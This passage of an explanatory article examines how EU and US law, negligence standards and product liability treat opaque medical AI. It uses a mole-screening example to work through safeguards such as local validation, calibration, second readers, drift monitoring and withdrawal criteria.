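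On the more plausible reading of the Act, a clinic can interpret a network's output without knowing what the network responded to, though no court has settled the question. The article requires an output that clinics can interpret, and a doctor can interpret "refer" if she knows what it means, how often it is right and when to distrust it. The instructions have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that some lawful systems won't have that ability. A strict reader could argue that nobody can interpret an output without knowing what produced it, and the Act's preamble gives this some support, since it says that deployers should be able to understand how a system works. But preambles don't create duties.

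Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, spot malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override the output and stop the system. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Another article requires the clinic to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

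The mole software could meet these requirements by asking for the doctor's opinion before showing its output with the predictive value, and by always letting her refer an unflagged patient. A heatmap might help, but Article 14 only mentions taking account of the available interpretation tools. The doctor also needs time for oversight, because her power to override the software is of little use if she is too busy to look at the moles.

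### How the AI Act fits with device law

The Medical Devices Regulation, which already applies to the mole software, requires a clinical evaluation, reliable performance, monitoring after sale, and instructions that state the intended purpose and remaining risks. It doesn't require an explanation of individual outputs. Because the software informs a diagnosis, it also needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products for the EU market.

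The notified body will check the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. Many of the two laws' requirements overlap, but the AI Act adds more detail about patient groups and about how clinicians interpret and oversee the output. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the European Commission will be able to limit AI Act requirements that duplicate device law, but companies have to meet both sets of requirements until it does.

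The July 2026 amendment postponed Articles 13 and 14, among other rules, so they won't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Device makers had hoped for more relief, and the European Parliament had proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws, but the final compromise left them in Section A.

Most of the AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14, doesn't apply directly to products in Section B. EU lawmakers would instead have to take its requirements into account when they write rules under device law. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would have a similar effect by making device law the main framework. It was still a proposal in May 2026, according to Taylor Wessing, so a company can't be certain that Articles 13 and 14 will apply directly to its device in 2028.

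### What a court would ask the doctor

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to show that the doctor's care fell below the legal standard and caused harm. In the United States, the standard is generally what a reasonably careful doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way and whether that practice withstands logical analysis.

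Neither standard requires her to explain the model. She has to justify her decision by what she knew, or should have known, at the time. A wrong output doesn't make her negligent by itself, and a good validation study doesn't excuse her for using the software on a kind of lesion nobody had tested it on. What she should be able to show depends on what she did:

| Software | Doctor's decision | What she should be able to show |
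|---|---|---|
| Flags the mole | Refers | The predictive value, which makes a referral reasonable |
| Flags the mole | Doesn't refer | A specific reason to doubt the flag, or evidence that the mole is harmless |
| Doesn't flag the mole | Doesn't refer | That she looked at the mole herself, took a usable photograph and told the patient when to come back |
| Doesn't flag the mole | Refers | What she found suspicious |

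The second row is the riskiest for her. Even if she considers a flagged mole harmless, the 6% chance of melanoma is enough for a referral, so "it looked harmless to me" is a weak defence for not referring her patient. Her defence would be stronger if the flagged photograph had included a ruler and the software didn't flag a second photograph without one. But the second photograph would prove little if she had taken five and kept the only one that wasn't flagged.

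A clinician can protect herself and her patient by recording her own opinion before she sees the software's output, then noting the output, the software version and her reasons. If she and the software disagree, a second doctor's opinion would strengthen the record.

No court seems to have published a judgment yet on whether a doctor was negligent to follow or overrule an opaque diagnostic output. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested how jurors might react in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). US adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. In some versions, telling them how often the AI was wrong made them less likely to blame the radiologist. The participants read short descriptions,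 whereas a real jury would hear experts and discuss the case.

The result suggests why doctors need both error rates and a record of their reasons. If a doctor dismissed a flag that turned out to be melanoma, a lawyer could tell the jury that the computer had found the cancer and the doctor had ignored it. The doctor could answer that 190 of every 235 flags are false alarms, but she would still have to show why she thought this flag was one of them.

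### What a court would ask the developer

The doctor can act on a known fault only if the developer tells her about it. In most US states, a device manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by giving their doctors adequate warnings. If the mole software's maker knew that rulers caused false flags and didn't warn her, it could be liable for the harm, but she would bear more of the responsibility if she had ignored a clear warning.

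Opacity makes it hard for a patient to prove that software was defective. The EU's new Product Liability Directive shifts part of this burden to developers. It explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a patient makes a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and present it in an easily understood form. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

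A court can also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can rebut the presumption, and logs, error rates and experiments on the stored photograph might help it do so, though a printout of every multiplication would not. A developer that had kept none of this evidence would have difficulty rebutting the presumption.

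### The kind of explanation each set of rules requires

| Setting | Explanation of a single output | Other information required or expected |
|---|---|---|
| US software exempt from device law | A basis that the professional can review, probably including the key variables | Inputs, method, data and validation results |
| US medical device | Not generally required. Regulators recommend giving the logic if it is available | Evidence of performance or equivalence, and instructions |
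| UK medical device | Not generally required. The same recommendation applies | Evidence of safety and performance, and instructions |
| EU medical device, from August 2028 | Probably not required, if users can interpret the output in other ways | Clinical evidence, limits of the system and effective human oversight |
| Negligence claim against a doctor | Not required, but useful if it affected her decision | Her reasons for the decision |
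| EU product liability claim | Possibly required after harm, if the dispute turns on it | Test results, logs and other evidence about the suspected defect |

A company can therefore satisfy most of these rules with an institutional explanation of how it built and tested the software, and a doctor can defend herself by justifying her decision. The US exemption comes closest to requiring an explanation of the output before anyone acts on it, but the FDA doesn't routinely check whether that explanation is accurate.

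## How to decide how much opacity is acceptable and manage the rest

A clinic can lawfully buy software whose outputs nobody can fully explain, but the law doesn't tell the clinic whether that is wise. To decide, it helps to replace the word "opaque" with a list. Residual opacity is what remains hidden after the developer has given every available explanation. For the mole software, it consists of a few specific unknowns:

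- which features of a photograph produced a given output
- whether a given output is one of the wrong ones
- how accurate the software is with this clinic's camera, rooms and patients
- how accurate it is for people who hardly appeared in the tests, such as those with dark skin
- which faults nobody has thought to look for
- whether its accuracy is changing.

Only the question of which features mattered is mainly about the network's inner workings. The other unknowns can exist even when people understand a device well. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) gives the example of the pulse oximeter, which shines light through a finger to measure the oxygen in the blood. Researchers had tested it mostly on white people. A study published in late 2020 found that it often overestimates oxygen in people with darker skin, making them seem less ill than they are.

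Trade secrets don't belong on the list, because the company could reveal them. If it refuses, the clinic can buy a different product.

### Four ways to set a limit

*The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* sorted 44 ethics papers by the standard they propose. Thirty defend one standard for every system, and the rest let it vary with the risk, with current practice and the alternatives, or with the values of patients and clinicians. Another possible limit on opacity is whether people can notice and correct errors in time. An early draft of the EU's AI Act, quoted in the review, similarly called for the people overseeing a system to be able to detect and address anomalies "as soon as possible".

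Four systems show how these limits differ. The first is the mole software. The second screens people with diabetes for eye damage and gives them a result without a clinician looking at the image. The third is a hypothetical program that recommends doses of fluid and of a blood-pressure drug for intensive-care patients with septic shock. The fourth is a language model that suggests diagnoses from a doctor's notes.

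A fixed minimum is easy to enforce, but its effect depends on what it contains. Fifteen of the 44 papers call for transparency about risks and benefits, 14 for post hoc explanations and 3 for models that people can read. Any of the four systems could meet the transparency requirement after testing. The language model would meet a requirement for post hoc explanations most easily, because it can write reasons for any answer, even if those reasons had no effect on the answer. A requirement for readable models would exclude the language model but allow a simple dosing formula that no trial had tested. A minimum such as the facts about data and performance that Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues list is still useful, but it doesn't show when a system that meets it is too opaque.

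Other writers want the requirement to rise with risk, invasiveness and irreversibility. Innani and colleagues say that predicting a patient's response to treatment may need stronger evidence of explainability than outlining cells on a slide, which a pathologist can inspect directly. This rule is strictest for the intensive-care program, since a wrong dose can kill within hours. It is stricter for the mole software's clearances than for its flags, because a clearance can send someone home with a melanoma that becomes incurable, while a flag leads only to an examination. The rule therefore has to apply to each kind of output separately, not to the product as a whole.

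High stakes also make accuracy more valuable. Suppose a good trial found that 27 of every 100 patients died with the intensive-care program and 30 with usual care. A hospital that rejected the program because nobody could explain it would accept three more deaths per 100 patients. Risk justifies demanding more assurance that a program works, but an explanation is only one source of it.

Comparing a system with the best available alternative avoids this mistake. The comparison favours automatic eye screening where patients would otherwise wait a year for a specialist, but may count against it where a specialist could read the image the same day. According to the review, Kempt and colleagues would adapt the standard to local conditions until access to experts is equal. The risk is that a health service treats the shortage of experts as permanent.

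The comparison can change quickly, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many hospitals adopted an algorithm from Epic, a health-record software company, to predict which patients would deteriorate. Nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning consider using it arguably no riskier at first than relying on hearsay and unreviewed studies. Eight months later, doctors knew much more about the disease, and both the virus and the patients had changed. Continuing to use the algorithm without an independent test was no longer acceptable, although it was as opaque as before.

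Under the fourth limit, more opacity is acceptable where errors are discovered soon enough to correct. A dermatologist corrects a false melanoma flag at the appointment, but a missed melanoma may not become apparent for a year. In eye screening, the patient may not be checked again until the next photograph, 12 months later. A doctor will notice an absurd suggestion from a language model, but she may not notice that the right diagnosis is missing from its list.

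The intensive-care program is the hardest case for this limit. If a patient dies two days after a dose, nobody can tell whether a different dose would have saved him, because some patients die even with the best treatment. Blood pressure responds within minutes, so the doctor seems able to correct any error at once, but only a comparison of many patients would reveal that the program's doses were wrong.

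The entries in this table are judgements, and they take the fixed minimum to be facts about data, testing and intended use:

| | Fixed minimum | Rises with risk | Best alternative | Errors noticed in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole software | Acceptable | Acceptable for flags, doubtful for clearances | Acceptable if it improves on what the doctor finds alone | Acceptable for flags, but not for clearances nobody checks |
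| Automatic eye screening | Acceptable | Doubtful, since nobody checks the result | Acceptable where specialists are scarce | Acceptable if someone rereads a sample |
| Intensive-care program | Acceptable once tested | Unacceptable without an explanation | Acceptable if a trial shows fewer deaths | Acceptable only if someone keeps comparing outcomes |
| Language model | Doubtful if nobody will describe its training data | Depends on the question | Acceptable if tests show that doctors do better with it | Acceptable for absurd suggestions, but not for omissions |

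The choice of limit matters most for the intensive-care program, which a hospital would have to reject under one limit but could adopt under another if the trial was good. Comparing the program with the alternatives is the better way to decide in this case, because it takes into account the patients who would die without the program. But the comparison doesn't show which safeguards to add. Asking which errors would otherwise go unnoticed is the most useful way to choose them.

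### Limiting and testing the use

The simplest safeguard is to use the software only on the kinds of cases it has been tested on. The clinic could limit it to adults, to moles on ordinary skin rather than under a nail, and to sharp photographs with no ruler in them. The doctor would then no longer need to know how the software handles other cases. The patients left out would still need a good alternative, though. If the clinic doesn't use the software on dark skin and gives those patients a quick look instead, it may only have replaced one risk with another.

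Local validation shows how accurate the software is where doctors will use it. The clinic can run it on its own stored photographs with known diagnoses. It can also run it on new patients for some months while doctors decide without seeing the outputs. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* illustrates the need for such tests with Epic's sepsis model, which performed far worse than advertised when researchers tested it on other patients. Its AUC was 0.63, and random guessing would give 0.5. A single family practice sees too few melanomas for a precise result, so practices with the same camera would have to pool their cases.

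Calibrated uncertainty helps with the question of whether a given output is wrong. The software's raw output of 0.81 is not an 81% chance of melanoma. A displayed probability s is calibrated if

P(melanoma | displayed probability = s) = s

so that about 30 of every 100 patients who get a result of 30% have melanoma. The developer can work out these probabilities by counting how many earlier patients with each raw output had the disease. They depend on how common melanoma is. A calibrated 30% in the family doctor's clinic, where 5% of patients have melanoma, would be about 8% at the screening day, where 1% do.

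Calibration is not enough on its own. In a clinic where 5% of patients have melanoma, software that displayed 5% for every patient would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A calibrated probability also describes a group, so a patient whose photograph contains a ruler may have a much lower chance of melanoma than the 30% displayed. When a language model uses words such as "very likely", they mean little until someone has compared them with actual diagnoses. A doctor can ask the model the same question several times to see whether its answers agree, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

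### When the software withholds an answer

Software can also withhold uncertain answers, which for the mole software are those with outputs close to the cutoff. Suppose it withholds the 150 least certain of 1,000 answers, and these include 3 of the 5 melanomas it would have missed. The 850 automated answers then include 2 misses, and a person has to do 150 extra readings, or 50 for each of the 3 melanomas.

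In this example, the software's uncertainty helps locate its errors. If it were unrelated to them, the 150 withheld answers would contain only 0.75 of the 5 misses on average. Finding misses by reading unflagged patients' photographs at random would take 153 readings for each miss.

But the reader still has to recognise the melanomas. Suppose the 150 photographs show 8 melanomas, 3 that the software would have missed and 5 that it would have flagged. If the reader finds a share r of them, the total number of missed melanomas is

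2 + 8 × (1 − r)

A reader who finds 80% of these 8 melanomas would bring the total down from 5 to 3.6. A reader who finds 62.5% would bring no gain, because the software finds that share by itself. Withholding therefore helps only if the reader does better than the software on the difficult cases. The family doctor finds 80% of all melanomas, but she may do worse on these, since moles that are hard for the software may be hard for her too. A dermatologist would be a safer choice.

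The result is much worse if the software is confident in its errors. Some melanomas have little pigment and look like harmless pink spots, and the software might give all 5 melanomas it misses an output near zero. None of them would be among the 150 withheld answers, so the clinic would pay for 150 readings and still miss all 5. It could even miss more, because the reader might overlook melanomas that the software would have flagged. Doctors might also trust the remaining clearances more because they know the software withholds doubtful cases.

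An output far from the cutoff can still be wrong, because it shows only that the photograph strongly matches a learned pattern, which may be the wrong one. The developer can add a separate check that withholds an answer if the photograph is blurred, contains a ruler or differs measurably from the training photographs. This check helps with unusual photographs, but not with a melanoma that looks like a common harmless spot. Someone has to read photographs with outputs far from the cutoff to find those errors.

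Withholding an answer also requires someone who can take over the case. In a district without eye specialists, a patient who gets no answer from an automatic screening system must either travel a long way or go without a result.

### Second readers, records and stopping rules

An independent reader judges a case without seeing the software's output. On the earlier figures, if the family doctor refers everyone she or the software suspects, she finds 4 more melanomas but makes 232 extra referrals. She therefore makes 57 unnecessary referrals for each additional melanoma, slightly more than the 50 she is willing to accept.

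A cheaper option would be for a dermatologist to read a random tenth of the photographs that the software clears. This would find few of the missed melanomas, but it would show roughly how common they are, including those the software cleared with high confidence. For every 10,000 patients, the dermatologist would read about 765 photographs, and about five of them would show a missed melanoma.

A log allows errors to be investigated later. It should contain the photograph, the software version, the output, the doctor's opinion before she saw the output, her decision and the eventual diagnosis. For a language model, it should also contain the doctor's exact question, because her wording can influence the answer. Innani and colleagues give the example of a pathologist who overrides an AI's tumour grade and records the disagreement in the report, which triggers a review. The log doesn't protect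 the first patient harmed by a fault, but it lets the developer rerun the case and look for similar ones.

Monitoring for drift means checking whether the software's performance is changing. The quickest sign is the number of flags. Suppose a group of practices photographs 1,000 patients a month and expects 235 flags. Chance alone gives this number a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.235 × 0.765) ≈ 13

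so it should fall outside the range from 195 to 275 in only about one month in 370. A month outside that range suggests that something has changed, such as the camera or the mix of patients.

The practices can't tell from the number of flags whether the software has started to miss more melanomas, though. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, it would miss 15 melanomas instead of 5, but the flags would fall only from 235 to 225, well within the normal range. To notice the change, the practices have to find out which patients they sent home later turned out to have melanoma, for example from a cancer registry, and that can take a year or more.

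Explanations might give an earlier warning. In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) proposes tracking whether a model's explanations change over time. If heatmaps began to highlight the skin beside the mole more often, the developer could look for a new shortcut before any diagnoses came back. The method would need faithful heatmaps, and Gigiu illustrates the framework only with a simulated sepsis alarm.

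Withdrawal criteria state in advance which findings would stop the software's use. Without them, a clinic that has paid for the software and reorganised its appointments can always find a reason to wait for more data. The practices might agree to stop if they find that the software cleared 10 or more of 50 melanomas. This will happen by chance about 2% of the time if its sensitivity is still 90%, and about 96% of the time if its sensitivity has fallen to 70%. A lower limit would detect smaller declines but stop good software more often.

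### Institutional explanations

The family doctor can't carry out most of these checks herself, so someone has to tell her what the developer and the health service have done. Theunissen and Browning call this an institutional explanation. It covers what the designers wanted the system to achieve, which values influenced the design, how they worked with clinicians, how they tested the system in practice and when the next audit is due. Theunissen and Browning argue that accuracy figures and post hoc explanations are useful only to clinicians who already have such reasons to rely on the system.

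They describe a patient whose cancer was gone after gruelling chemotherapy. Staff told her that, according to a machine-learning system, another round would make a recurrence much less likely. They pressed her to agree, but they couldn't say how developers had trained the system, which cancers it was most reliable for or when anyone had last evaluated it. This information would have helped her judge the prediction, though she would still have had to decide whether the benefit was worth more chemotherapy.

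Theunissen and Browning are less convincing when they argue that an explanation wouldn't have helped with the pneumonia model. They say it would have correctly identified asthma as the reason for the low predicted risk, and that no single input represented aggressive treatment. But the researchers noticed the problem because they saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and they later used a readable model to find similar problems with other diseases. An institutional explanation can include such faults only after someone has found them.

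A more general objection is that institutional explanations require doctors to trust companies that profit from selling the software. Theunissen and Browning compare accuracy figures and post hoc explanations to a surgical consent form. The form reassures patients only because they already trust medicine, with its long training, certification and peer oversight, and software companies have no comparable history.

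Interviews suggest that many people share this concern. In *From resistance to reliance* (2026), 16 of 18 radiologists said that the institution behind an AI system affects their trust, with a preference for universities and other non-commercial developers. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* (2023), people discussing software for use during childbirth thought that developing tools for profit went against the public good. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review of interview studies, found that patients and clinicians worry that companies may lie about or embellish their results. These studies don't show how often companies mislead people.

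The objection is strong against claims that only the company can verify, and much weaker against claims that others can test. If a company says it tested its software at two other clinics, a doctor has to trust the company. She needs less trust if an independent group has run the software on photographs from her own practice. Eleven of the 18 radiologists said evidence such as large trials or peer-reviewed publications would increase their trust, and some people in the 2024 review would find regulation sufficient. According to the same review, clinicians may use a widespread system they don't trust because they have come to depend on it. A company therefore can't treat heavy use of its product as evidence of trust.

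### Whether hospitals check

Most US hospitals say they check their predictive AI. A September 2025 brief from ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, gives these results from a 2024 survey of hospitals that use it:

| | At least some models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated for accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Evaluated for bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
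| Evaluated or monitored after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that evaluated all or most models had risen since 2023, when it was 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that the survey asked about evaluation with data from the hospital or its health system, so these figures concern local validation.

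ONC's survey estimates are weak evidence of how well hospitals evaluated their models, because a hospital that compared a few dozen predictions with outcomes could give the same answer as one that carried out a careful study. Only about half of the hospitals responded, although ONC adjusted its estimates for this. The respondent was supposed to be the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, yet almost one in five didn't know whether anyone monitored the models after they were introduced.

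Poorer hospitals seem less likely to test AI models themselves. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes Nong and colleagues' analysis of the 2023 survey. Local evaluation was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had developed their own models. Nong and colleagues suggest that other hospitals may skip it because of the cost, a lack of technical capacity or a belief that nobody requires it. The hospitals least able to test a product may therefore depend most on the company's claims. Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025), in a scientific advisory on heart and stroke care, also report considerable variation in local validation, bias assessment and monitoring.

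Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share in 2024. The most common use was writing notes from recorded consultations, but 54% of hospitals used some form of AI for clinical decision support. The 2024 evaluation figures cover only predictive AI, so they don't show whether hospitals test their generative AI.

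These surveys also don't cover family practices. ONC found that 66% of hospitals using predictive AI had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it. A small practice is unlikely to have one, so a regional health service or a group of practices would have to organise the tests of the mole software.

### A statement of residual opacity for the mole software

British health services already use a suitable format for recording the results. Gigiu explains that NHS safety standards require a hazard log, which lists each hazard with its controls and supporting evidence, and a safety case, which shows that the remaining risks are acceptable. The standards don't specify what evidence an opaque model needs, but a one-page statement could fill part of that gap. The following example uses invented details and assumes several practices pool their results.

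The software is meant to help family doctors decide whether an adult's mole needs a specialist's opinion. The doctor looks at every mole and records her opinion before she sees the software's output.

What is known:

- "Refer" means that the photograph resembles melanomas that a pathologist has confirmed.
- The software flags 90% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles. In these practices, about one flag in five is a melanoma, and about one clearance in 153 is a missed melanoma.
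- A ruler can cause a false flag, and blurred photographs make the output unreliable.

What is unknown, and what the practices do about it:

| Unknown | Measure | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which features caused a flag | A specialist examines every flagged mole | The cause may remain unknown |
| Whether a particular clearance is wrong | The doctor gives her own opinion first, and a dermatologist reads the 150 least certain photographs in 1,000 | Confident errors that the doctor also makes |
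| How accurate the software is with the practices' cameras and rooms | A silent trial before use | Rare problems |
| How accurate it is on dark skin | The practices don't use it for these patients and offer them a dermatologist's opinion | Its accuracy, until a large enough study reports |
| Which faults nobody has looked for | A log of every case, and a dermatologist's reading of a random tenth of clearances | Faults too rare to appear in the sample |
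| Whether its accuracy is changing | A monthly count of flags and a yearly check against the cancer registry | Missed melanomas that have not yet come to light |

The practices stop using the software if:

- it has cleared 10 or more of the last 50 confirmed melanomas
- doctors have stopped looking at the moles themselves
- the developer fails to report a known fault.

They suspend it if:

- it flags fewer than 195 or more than 275 of 1,000 patients in a month, until someone finds the cause
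- the camera or the software version changes, until they have repeated the local tests.

All counts include answers that the software calculated but withheld. The lead doctor can stop use of the software at any time without asking the developer. The next full audit is due in 12 months.
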